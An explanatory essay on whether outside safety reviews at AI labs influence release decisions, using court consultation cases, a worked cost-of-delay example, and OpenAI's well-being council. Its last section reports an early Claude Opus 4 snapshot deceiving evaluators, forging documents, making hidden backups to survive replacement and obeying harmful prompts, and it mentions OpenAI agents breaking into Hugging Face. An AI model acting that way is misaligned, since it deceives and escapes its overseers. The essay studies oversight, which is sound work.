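# Do outside safety reviews at AI companies shape decisions or follow them?

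## How to tell a real consultation from a formality

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often ask outsiders to examine their models or safety practices. Outside review includes laboratory-style testing, advisory councils, document audits and investigations after accidents. Much of it is voluntary, though some laws now require it. The company usually chooses the reviewer.

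An outside safety review can inform a decision the company has yet to make or support one it made weeks earlier. The public can't easily tell which happened, because in both cases it sees a new model and a document mentioning that outside experts took part. Telling the two apart requires the dates of the review and the decision, and some idea of who could have stopped the release.

### Testing, advice, audit and investigation

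Testing is the most familiar form of outside review. Evaluators are outside organisations, such as METR or Apollo Research, that test AI models or assess a developer's safety claims. In testing, an evaluator gets access to a model and tries to find out what harm it could do and whether its safeguards work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several roles for testers in its report on third-party assessments. Some re-run the developer's own tests, some use their own methods, and some act more or less as extra staff in a field where the company lacks expertise. A clean result means something different in each case. Someone who re-runs the company's tests may catch a scoring error but will not find a danger the company never thought to test for.

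Advisers give a judgement, often without using the model. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news brief, that the company planned a "Frontier Risk Council" of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners to work closely with its teams. Advice can come when a product is still an idea and there is nothing to test, and it tends to leave the thinnest record.

Auditors check the company's written work. They may check whether a test measures what the company claims, or review the whole argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough. Some developers make that argument in a risk report, which explains how much risk their models pose and why. The weakness of auditing, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, is that documents describe how safeguards were designed to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

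Investigations begin after something has gone wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions one such investigation, into the summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also describes a newer arrangement that combines testing with audit, in which four evaluators will have access to OpenAI's unreleased models, source code and training data.

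### From training to launch

A release decision is the company's choice to make a model or feature available, including the earlier steps that make that choice hard to reverse. Those steps can begin in training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve developers and found that nine had commitments on when to test, typically during training, before deployment and afterwards. OpenAI now aims to have its own first checkpoint earlier than before. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called the full version, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation, an aspiration.

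Internal tests come next, usually in two rounds. The company's staff first measure whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards, test those, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes scalable tests that approximate dangerous abilities, and says human experts and outside evaluators provide further evidence on whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

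If an outside tester gets a model shortly before the public does, the company's own employees may already be using it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development into research in sealed environments, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances. The tester may therefore be in time to influence the decision to release the model publicly, but too late to influence the decision to deploy it internally.

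Outside tests run alongside the internal ones or after them. Then somebody signs off, accepting the remaining risk on the company's behalf. The company announces the model, launches it, and publishes a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests and safeguards. In practice, though, a company can announce a feature months before anyone signs off on it, and the announcement changes the choice facing the person who signs.

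Outside reviewers have more influence early in a model's development but better evidence later. The Frontier Model Forum advises that reviews of test methods are most useful early, while the company can still refine the tests. A model changes during training, though, so an evaluator who tests an early version learns less about the product people will use. A company that wants both influence and evidence has to bring reviewers in twice or leave room in the schedule for a delay at the end.

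### Who has the final say

At OpenAI, outsiders advise the company's leaders, who make the decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on catastrophic risk, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger protection, and that its guidance then goes to leadership "for final decisions".

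The later documents are vaguer. Under the 2026 governance framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law, a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved" for further development and internal use, but OpenAI doesn't specify who approves it. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the older framework for detail on deployment governance. It also "may solicit and obtain" input from outside experts, including opinions to assist the Safety Advisory Group on a proposed deployment. The firm promise in the document is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection, but someone at OpenAI still has to judge what is acceptable. In its post of November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Read literally, this makes even the internal group's part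 optional, though it could be loose drafting in a blog post.

These rules are also changing. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. That same month, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a dispute over who does the internal work. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remains. An earlier revision, in April 2025, had already widened the company's discretion. According to Fortune (2025), it left room to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under a rule like that, an outside tester's finding that could have stopped a release might no longer stop it once a competitor has launched a similar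 model.

OpenAI is not unusual in this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. They found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to serious steps such as pausing development, and they could not tell from most frameworks who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic documented anything like an executive risk officer. METR's comparison from the same year found conditions for halting a deployment in eight of the twelve policies. Both studies assessed documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. Still, the published policies seldom show whether an outside reviewer could have stopped a release.

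### The four Gunning principles

English courts have been sorting real consultations from empty ones for decades, in cases about public bodies. In *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), a judge quashed a London council's decision to close two schools because of the way it had consulted beforehand, particularly with parents. He accepted four requirements that one of the barristers had put to him, and the Supreme Court endorsed them in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014):

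1. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for a proposal to allow an intelligent response.
3. It must allow adequate time for people to consider and respond.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides.

Monckton Chambers' *R Moseley v LB Haringey* (2014), a barristers' note on the case, explains "formative stage" as early enough in the decision-making to influence the outcome. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Backing just one horse in a consultation process can be unfair* (2014) says the most common allegation is that the consultation missed this stage because the authority had made up its mind enough that it was "just going through the motions".

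In *Moseley*, the Supreme Court held that Haringey council's consultation was unlawful, although it had looked respectable. Central government had cut the money it paid councils to relieve poorer residents of council tax, a local property tax. Haringey hand-delivered a consultation document to each of the 36,000 households that received the relief, took responses for nearly three months and got back 1,251 questionnaires. It then spared disabled residents the cut, partly because of the responses. But Haringey had presented it as "an accomplished fact" that claimants would bear the shortfall, and had asked only how to share the burden among them. The document didn't mention that the council could instead raise council tax, cut services or draw on its reserves of £76.8 million. Some 58% of English councils had absorbed at least part of the shortfall by other means. Birmingham, which favoured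 much the same policy, had told its residents about the alternatives, and Lord Wilson called its presentation fair.

A consultation can change a real detail even when the main decision is not open to change. For example, an AI company might ask a reviewer which safeguards to add to a model when the question in doubt is whether to release it at all.

None of this binds an AI company. Lord Reed pointed out in *Moseley* that even public authorities have no general common-law duty to consult the people a measure affects. Such a duty comes from a statute or from a legitimate expectation, which usually rests on a sufficient interest or on a promise or practice of consulting. A private company can also promise to consult. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company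 that has written only that it "may" consult has committed to little that it could violate.

The principles do offer a standard for judging a consultation. An outsider can often establish when a review took place, what material the reviewer had and how many days the work lasted. Conscientious consideration is much harder to check, because it depends on what the decision-makers were thinking, and the English courts do not require an authority to publish every response it receives. The principles also do not require the authority to agree with anyone, so a consultation could meet all four and be genuine even if the company then released the model against the reviewer's advice.

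### Predetermination and the whaling agreement

American environmental law focuses on when the decision-maker became committed. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to examine environmental effects before taking major actions. An agency that commits first and studies the effects afterwards has predetermined the outcome.

The Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) concerned the Makah, a tribe in Washington State with a treaty right to hunt whales, who wanted to resume hunting after seventy years. In 1995 they asked the US government to help them get a quota from the International Whaling Commission. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed a contract promising to propose the quota, though it had made no environmental assessment. More than a year later, after opponents complained, NOAA agreed to prepare one, and it produced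 a draft 28 days later. On 13 October 1997 the agency signed a second agreement with the tribe. On 17 October it issued the final assessment, which found no significant impact, and the Commission met the next day.

The judges ruled two to one that the assessment came too late. An agency has to do this work before any "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", and they held that NOAA had made that commitment by signing the 1996 contract. A finding of serious harm after that might have put NOAA in breach of its own agreement, which made such a finding less likely. The judges accepted that an agency may start with a preferred option and even name it. They also said NOAA could have remained free to change course by making its promise conditional on the assessment's result.

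Judge Kleinfeld dissented, and his objections apply well to AI companies. He wrote that the agency naturally knew what answer it wanted, since it would not otherwise have gone to the trouble. Nobody had identified an error in the assessment, and a motive to slant a document does not prove that the document is slanted. If courts punish written signs of preference, officials will stop writing them down and will pick assessors whose views they already know. He also disagreed with the majority about when the agency had committed itself. NOAA still had to issue regulations before whaling could begin, so in his view nothing irreversible had happened. By his reasoning, an AI company remains free to change course until launch, while by the majority's it may lose that freedom when it signs a contract months earlier.

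The majority's approach seems better for identifying when pressure on a reviewer begins, and Kleinfeld's for not reading too much into that pressure, since an assessor under pressure can still be right. In this dispute, the doubts about substance proved justified. The court ordered a new assessment, NOAA wrote one, and the tribe's opponents sued again. In *Anderson v. Evans* (2004, on FindLaw), the Ninth Circuit found that substantial questions remained and that the government should have completed a full impact study before approving the quota. The remedy was slow. Makah hunters had killed a grey whale in May 1999, a year before the first ruling, according to NOAA's later assessment. Agencies also win most such lawsuits. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted federal agencies as the winners in 71% of the substantive appeals it reviewed for 2025, though that figure covers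 every kind of claim under the statute, not just predetermination.

To look for predetermination at a private company, outsiders can check whether it made a dated commitment before the review. Such a commitment does not show that the review was wrong, and outsiders rarely have the evidence to establish the sequence. The judges in *Metcalf* could read the contracts and an internal email announcing that the government agencies had agreed to back the tribe. People outside an AI company usually have to rely on public announcements and whatever journalists or lawsuits uncover.

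### What delay costs

Timing matters for a reason that a little arithmetic brings out. The example is invented, and so are all its numbers.

In a hypothetical case, a model has a 10% chance of containing a severe flaw, and a flaw that reaches the public causes a loss of 30 units. Without a review, the expected loss is 0.10 × 30 = 3 units. The company hires a reviewer who detects 70% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. After an alarm, the company delays the release, which adds a loss of 1 unit but removes any flaw. Delaying without an alarm achieves nothing, because nobody knows what to repair.

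Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the flaw, and the reviewer would catch 70 of them. Of the 900 sound models, 45 would set off a false alarm. The company would therefore delay 115 models, losing 115 units, and release 30 flawed ones, losing 900. The total loss would be 1,015 units, or about 1.0 per model instead of 3.

Of the 115 models that set off an alarm, 70 have the flaw, so after an alarm the chance of a flaw is about 61%. If the company releases the model anyway, its expected loss is 0.61 × 30, or roughly 18 units. Delaying the release is better only if the loss from the delay is smaller than that.

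| Cost of delay (units) | Cheaper response to an alarm | Expected loss per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | delay | 1.0 |
| 5 | delay | 1.5 |
| 10 | delay | 2.1 |
| 15 | delay | 2.6 |
| 25 | release anyway | 3.0 |

The reviewer in the last row finds the same flaws as accurately as in the first, but the expected loss is the same as it would be without her because acting on her finding now causes a larger loss. A company increases that loss when it announces a launch date, signs contracts with customers or builds other products on top of the model. A better reviewer helps only up to a point. Even one who never errs cannot make delay worthwhile once the loss from delay exceeds 30 units, the full loss from the flaw.

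The 30 units of harm may also fall largely on other people. If the company expects to bear only a third of the harm, delay is worthwhile for it only up to about 6 units. Two firms with the same model and the same finding can therefore act differently, and the one that releases may have read the finding correctly. Nobody can estimate these numbers for a real model with any confidence, so the example only illustrates the trade-off. It does give "formative stage" a workable meaning for a company, as the period in which it would still lose little enough from a delay to act on a bad finding.

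### Five questions to put to a review

The legal tests and the arithmetic lead to the same short list.

1. Could the decision still change when the findings arrived? The evidence is the date of the findings set against the dates of announcements, contracts, internal deployment and sign-off. A promise that the company made conditional on the review counts for less than a flat one.
2. What did the reviewer see, and for how long? A tester may have had the final model or an earlier version, with its safeguards on or off, for two months or three days. Haringey's residents had plenty of time and lacked the alternatives.
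3. Who received the findings? A report that goes to the research team may never reach the executive who signs off.
4. What changed? This could be a delay, a new safeguard, a narrower release or a corrected claim in the system card. It helps to ask whether the change touched the main decision or, as in Haringey, a detail within it.
5. What did the company or the reviewer publish? Without publication outsiders can answer none of the other questions, and a company that controls the text can leave out the awkward parts.

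The fourth question can't settle the matter alone, because an honest review usually changes nothing. In the invented example, the reviewer raises no alarm on 885 of 1,000 models. Ten honest reviews in a row would raise no alarm about 29% of the time, and twenty in a row about 9% of the time, so twenty releases without an alarm would be stronger evidence of a formality. For a single review, it is more useful to know whether the company had said beforehand what result would make it stop.

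The opposite mistake is to dismiss every late review. Findings that arrive after launch cannot have shaped that launch, even if the company later suggests they did, but they may well shape the next model, the next round of tests or the next version of the policy. Similarly, the judges in *Moseley* declined to make Haringey consult again on a scheme that would by then have been running for two years, but they expected the council to follow their ruling if it ever revised the scheme.

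## OpenAI's well-being council and the plan for adult content in ChatGPT

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI is a group of outside researchers who advise the company on how ChatGPT affects people's mental health and relationships. OpenAI announced the council's members on 14 October 2025. On the same day, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for adults. The council reportedly objected, and in March 2026 OpenAI put the feature on hold.

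It is hard to establish whether the council contributed to that. Its members advise OpenAI but don't test models, so they produce no results for outsiders to check. Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### A council without a veto

OpenAI informally consulted many of the council's future members during 2025, a year in which it came under pressure over younger users. In August the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had killed himself in April, sued the company. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, opened an inquiry into how chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI,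 could harm children and teenagers, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

OpenAI described the council publicly on 2 September, soon after the lawsuit. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company wrote that it had begun convening the experts "earlier this year", which suggests that it started before the lawsuit. The experts would help define and measure well-being, set priorities and design future safeguards. They would also advise on product, research and policy decisions, but the company wrote that "OpenAI remains accountable for the choices we make".

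OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the formal announcement six weeks later, contained nearly the same sentence: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". This is fair, since advisers with no authority shouldn't be blamed for what a company does, but it also means that the council cannot block OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI promised regular check-ins, recurring meetings and some sharing of the results. It did not commit to consulting the council before any particular kind of decision, or to responding to its advice.

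### The eight members and the missing specialist

Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI establishes eight-member wellness council to guide healthy AI interactions*, wrote that the council's task was to define standards for healthy interactions with the company's products. Most of the members study technology and mental health. David Bickham researches young people's use of social media at Boston Children's Hospital, and Mathilde Cerioli works on AI and child development at a nonprofit. Munmun De Choudhury, Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, David Mohr and Andrew Przybylski are professors who study how technology affects behaviour or mental health. Sara Johansen founded Stanford's Digital Mental Health Clinic. Robert Ross, a former paediatrician, used to run a large Californian health foundation. By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed only six names, without Johansen and Przybylski, and gave no reason for the change.

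None of the council's eight members specialized in suicide prevention. The technology site Ars Technica put this in its launch-day headline, *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) repeated the criticism, citing the lawsuit over a teenager's death.

Outside the council, OpenAI runs a Global Physician Network of more than 250 doctors, some of whom work with it on psychiatry and crisis intervention. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that more than 170 mental health experts had helped the company retrain ChatGPT's default model. By the company's own measure, the retraining cut the share of unsatisfactory replies by 65–80%. But those experts worked on how the model should answer someone in distress, while the council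 advised on the company's broader approach to well-being. Whether to offer erotica at all looks like a question for the council. One of its members reportedly raised the issue of suicide, so the lack of a specialist on the council may have mattered less than the critics feared. A specialist could still have told OpenAI how strong the evidence was.

The members do not seem to have opposed all attachment between people and chatbots. De Choudhury told Ars Technica that human connection is valuable, but that a one-sided bond with a machine "can be better than not having any connection at all" for people who lack it. The council's first meeting had focused on AI's benefits. A unanimous objection from such a group should count for more than one from known opponents of the technology.

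### Announced on the same day

Altman posted his plan for adult content on X hours after OpenAI introduced the council. The post surprised and frustrated OpenAI staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. He wrote that OpenAI could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. In the post, which Gülen also covered, he said this was because the company had mitigated serious mental health issues and had new tools. OpenAI had already announced parental controls and automatic age detection. The feature was due in December. If employees had no warning of the post, OpenAI probably hadn't consulted the council about it.

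OpenAI has faced the question of whether to allow adult content since early 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation of March 2026, which Hindustan Times carried in full or in part as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. Executives noticed then that AI Dungeon, a text game running on OpenAI's models, was producing a lot of sexual material, some of it violent and some of it unprompted. OpenAI removed the game and banned erotica later that year. From mid-2024 it said publicly that it was exploring how to allow such content in "age-appropriate contexts". Some employees and executives proposed a set of porn-related products that year, but others objected and the ideas came to nothing.

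So for at least a year the plan was still at what English courts call a formative stage, and OpenAI could have asked outsiders whether to pursue it. It was already talking to several future council members during 2025. The published accounts don't show whether erotica came up in those conversations or at the council's first session, the week before Altman's post.

OpenAI officials told the Journal that they weren't comfortable banning sexual content for adults, and some staff worried that the ban relied on the same logic once used to suppress LGBT material. Altman had also suggested that explicit content would probably increase growth and revenue.

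### What the members objected to

According to the Journal, council members expressed strong reservations about the plan, and OpenAI then told them it was going ahead anyway. When they met company representatives for an update in January 2026, they were "unanimous—and furious". The Decoder describes this as a vote, but the Journal's account of the meeting doesn't mention one.

One objection was that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. A member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". The other objection was that minors would get access to the erotica. Both risks can affect the same person. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after falling in love with a chatbot made by another company, Character.AI, and exchanging explicit messages with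 it, according to his mother's lawsuit. Character.AI settled the case.

A reported error rate supports the objection about minors, although it isn't clear whether the council had seen it. OpenAI's system estimates a user's age from how the person uses ChatGPT. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that at one point it classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the system would treat roughly 12 million of them as adults. Fewer than that would look for erotica, but even at half the error rate, the system would treat about six million minors as adults.

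Nobody has said when OpenAI measured the figure or on which users. Accounts that draw on the Financial Times put the error at about 10% or a little more, and The Next Web interprets this as one user in ten, which is different from one minor in ten. A company can also usually lower this kind of error by making the system stricter, but the system then treats more adults as children. Coverage of the dispute cites no published OpenAI figure for either error rate. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the system performs much like others in the industry and will never be completely foolproof. That is probably true, but the council had asked whether the industry's usual performance is good enough for this purpose.

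The accounts of the January meeting, the members' anger and the 12% figure come from unnamed people. The Journal also reviewed internal documents in which OpenAI's own staff listed risks, including compulsive use, emotional overreliance, a drift towards more extreme material and the crowding out of real relationships. OpenAI confirmed the plan, and its spokeswoman described the content as smut rather than pornography. She added that the company trains its models not to encourage exclusive relationships with users.

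### Two delays and an indefinite hold

OpenAI did not launch the feature in December and moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, but it still meant to release the feature eventually. The Journal's investigation came out later that month. On 26 March OpenAI confirmed that it had put the plan on hold with no date, after the Financial Times first reported it.

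By then outlets had reported at least seven causes, apart from the council.

| Reported cause | Who gave it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Other work mattered to more users | OpenAI | Engadget |
| Too little evidence on the effects of erotic chats and attachment | OpenAI | Engadget |
| A return to core products such as coding assistants | OpenAI | Engadget |
| Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios | Unnamed people | The Next Web |
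| Errors in age prediction | Unnamed people | the Journal |
| Staff doubts about whether erotica fitted OpenAI's mission | Unnamed people | The Star |
| Investors' fear for the company's reputation, with "relatively small upside" | Unnamed people | The Next Web |

The investors had recently seen Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, draw condemnation around the world for producing fake nude images of real people, including children. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths.

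One senior employee left OpenAI over the plan and told the Financial Times that AI shouldn't replace friends or family. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president for product policy, had also spoken out against it. OpenAI later fired her. The company says the firing concerned an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and had nothing to do with her opposition.

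OpenAI has not revived the feature. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, reported that it still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. OpenAI has since concentrated on younger users. It launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026 and released tools against child sexual abuse material in November, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*.

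### Did the objection matter?

One reading is that OpenAI briefed its advisers on a decision it had already made. The dates support this, because the council had met only once when Altman announced the feature and the month it would launch. If OpenAI had wanted the council's judgement on whether to offer erotica, the council would have met to discuss it before the announcement. OpenAI later told the members it was going ahead despite their reservations, and in early March, some weeks after the angry meeting, it still intended to launch.

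However, an announcement is a weaker commitment than a contract. The US whaling agency in *Metcalf v. Daley* had signed a promise to the Makah, whereas OpenAI had only promised ChatGPT's users a feature, which it could still cancel. In the same week that OpenAI shelved the adult feature, it closed Sora, its video app, and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney as a result. If it was willing to do that, it could presumably have dropped the adult feature in January too. OpenAI had already decided to build the feature when the council objected, but the decision to launch it was still open.

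The objection may still have contributed to the delay. The best evidence is OpenAI's explanation on 26 March that it wanted long-term research into explicit conversations and emotional attachment. Emotional dependence was one of the council's two main worries. Briefly's *OpenAI "indefinitely" shelves plans for erotic ChatGPT* also relays a claim by insiders that OpenAI considered abandoning the plan entirely "as advisors warned" about unhealthy attachments, though "as" could mean either "because" or "while".

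However, OpenAI's staff had identified the same danger in their own documents, so the company could have reached its stated reason without the council. The January meeting can't have caused the delay from December, although the members' earlier reservations may have contributed. Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* (2026) attributes the earlier delays to internal debate over whether to scrap the feature, and the mounting concerns to employees and investors.

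The council may also have influenced OpenAI through the press, and the leak of its members' objections may have mattered more than the meeting. OpenAI postponed the feature before the Journal published the objections and shelved it indefinitely afterwards. By then, any investor worried about the company's reputation could read the phrase "sexy suicide coach" in a newspaper. This explanation is a guess, because no one has reported that the coverage changed an investor's mind.

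On the present evidence, the council came too late to influence OpenAI's decision to build the feature, but early enough to influence the decision to launch it. Its objection wasn't enough by itself, since OpenAI heard it and carried on. The company stopped when it also had models that produced illegal material, unreliable age checks and unhappy investors. Any one of these might have been enough, so it is hard to tell how much the council contributed.

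Internal records could help clarify whether the council influenced the decision. The most useful would be any document recommending the March postponement, because it would show whether the decision-makers knew of the council's objection. Minutes of the January meeting would show whether OpenAI asked for the council's advice or just presented its plan. It would also help to know whether OpenAI made any changes between January and March that the members had asked for, such as setting a maximum error rate for the age checks. The plan to allow erotic text but no images, voice or video looks like a concession, but the published accounts don't give its date. Lawsuits sometimes make such documents public. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, but over claims that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others, so erotica may never come up.

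If OpenAI revives the feature, it could also provide evidence by publishing the research it promised and consulting the council before it announces a launch date.

### The earlier advice on parental controls

OpenAI had used some of the same experts differently a few months earlier. In its post of 2 September 2025, it promised controls that would let parents link their account to a teenager's, turn off features such as memory, and be notified if the system detected that the teenager was in acute distress. According to *Friend or Tool?*, by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the controls went live on 29 September and also let parents limit replies about subjects such as dieting and sexuality.

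While developing its parental controls, OpenAI consulted individual council members about which controls to build first and how best to notify parents. It says their feedback shaped the tone of the messages, so that they would feel caring and respectful to both the teenager and the family. These members knew the subject and gave their advice early enough to influence the product, and OpenAI credits them with a specific change.

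The advice on parental controls also concerned details. OpenAI was already building the controls, and a lawsuit over a teenager's death gave it a strong reason to finish them. Rewording a notification costs almost nothing, while giving up erotica meant giving up revenue that Altman expected. The experts and the company both wanted parental controls but disagreed about erotica, so we can learn little from the controls about how OpenAI treats advice it would rather not hear. The council as a body also had no part in the first version of the controls, which launched before its opening session in October. In September, OpenAI wrote that the council would help with "future iterations".

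OpenAI is the only source for the council's influence on the notifications, and it had an interest in showing that it listens. Its announcement includes neither the earlier wording nor the members' comments, so outsiders can't tell how much the notifications changed.

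## Outside testers in the weeks before a model's release

The public has had to piece together from leaks what OpenAI did with its well-being council's opinions. Outside testing before a model's launch is better documented. The company often summarizes the evaluators' findings in the model's system card, so outsiders can sometimes compare them with what the company did next.

In the best-documented case, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released a later version in May 2025 and published Apollo's advice in the system card.

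### What a tester receives

The company usually gives the tester access to one or two checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. It may also switch off some of the safeguards, which helps the tester find out what the model can do but makes the model less like the product people will use.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had access to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter that blocks dangerous biological content turned off. The newer version outscored every human expert who had taken SecureBio's test of practical virology. But SecureBio could not draw a clear conclusion about how accurately the released product would refuse harmful requests, because the product would have the filter. Three of its biologists spent about 22 hours in total questioning the two versions by hand, but they did not systematically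 test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards.

Testers also need information. In June 2026, METR (2026) received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which appears to mean one with fewer safeguards. It could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and it had OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. Apollo had less information about Claude Opus 4. It did not know how Anthropic had trained the model or which safeguards the company would add at launch. Companies have a reason to withhold such details, since competitors could use them, but without them a tester can't easily tell an unfinished model from a finished one with a serious fault.

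Findings about a model's abilities probably stay accurate longer than findings about its behaviour when training continues past the version outsiders tested. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4 for dangerous abilities. Different snapshots did better in different fields, so it took the cautious approach of giving its leaders the scores for all of them. Further training can improve or worsen a model's behaviour, and only retesting can show which.

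### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). Apollo tested an early snapshot for scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people in charge. Its tests put a model in an invented workplace and give it a goal that conflicts with what its developers want. Apollo only states the goal in the mild form of the test, but in the strong form it also tells the model that it must achieve the goal and that nothing else matters.

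The early version of Opus 4 deceived people in these tests more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. In one scenario, a fictional farming company was replacing the model, and the model forged a legally binding commitment to animal welfare and a regulator's approval of it. It also made hidden backups and wrote a script to keep its ethical rules in force after it was replaced. The script contained mistakes and would probably have failed even in the test. Apollo judged that the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but it found the rates of deception so high that it advised against deploying that version "either internally or externally".

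Anthropic believed that most of Apollo's findings, though not all, arose because the snapshot obeyed harmful system prompts far too readily. A system prompt is the instructions that a developer or business places at the start of a conversation. In Anthropic's own tests, an early snapshot told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts with instructions to pursue a goal "at any cost", so an overly obedient model would do badly on them.

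While investigating the fault, Anthropic's staff discovered that they had accidentally omitted the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. They restored it but did not think the omission was the whole cause, and they needed several other changes to the training to bring the problem under control.

Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 without having Apollo's tests repeated on the final version. It had run similar scenarios of its own and believed from the results that the model now behaved roughly like other models already in use. Anthropic (2025) later explained in a pilot risk report that Apollo never gave it the full details of the tests. Its staff therefore may not have been able to run them. An evaluator has good reason to keep its tests private, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them, but in this case the secrecy meant that only Apollo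 could check whether the problem was gone.

Apollo tested the released model after the launch and published the results in June in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. With the mild prompt, the released model schemed about half as often as the early one, but still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. With the strong prompt, there was no significant change, with four tasks showing less scheming and three showing more. Anthropic's changes had therefore worked where the prompt was mild. Its claim that the model was in line with others seems too generous when compared with its own Sonnet models, though it may hold for other companies' models.

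By then Apollo was unsure whether its recommendation had been right or too cautious, partly because it had known so little about Anthropic's safeguards. It called this advice a "soft recommendation" against deploying that snapshot before further investigation and safety training. Anthropic had done some of both by launch, so the release did not clearly go against the advice.

### Would Anthropic have fixed the model anyway?

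Anthropic would probably have made the changes without Apollo. In the system card, it wrote that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what its staff had already seen in the same snapshot. It ranked the model's obedience to harmful prompts as the most concerning problem in its own testing. According to the pilot risk report, Anthropic's alignment tests also affected Opus 4's training, mainly by influencing how much safety training the model got and how far that training dealt with system prompts.

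However, all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its own tests had caught the fault. It didn't disclose when its staff found the missing dataset or when Apollo reported. The forged document in one of Apollo's transcripts is dated 29 April 2025, and Apollo gave its scenarios believable dates because models had begun to notice implausible ones. If Apollo ran that test around then, it was testing about three weeks before the launch, which would have left time to change the training.

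Apollo could still have contributed something the internal tests could not, because it had run the same scenarios on other companies' models and could tell Anthropic that this snapshot was unusual for the industry. Anthropic called the increase over its previous model "highly concerning". A warning based on the industry comparison may have led Anthropic to give the problem higher priority or try harder to fix it, but nobody outside the company has seen evidence either way. Anthropic later gave METR the private version of Apollo's report, so at least one outsider has seen more of what Apollo told the company.

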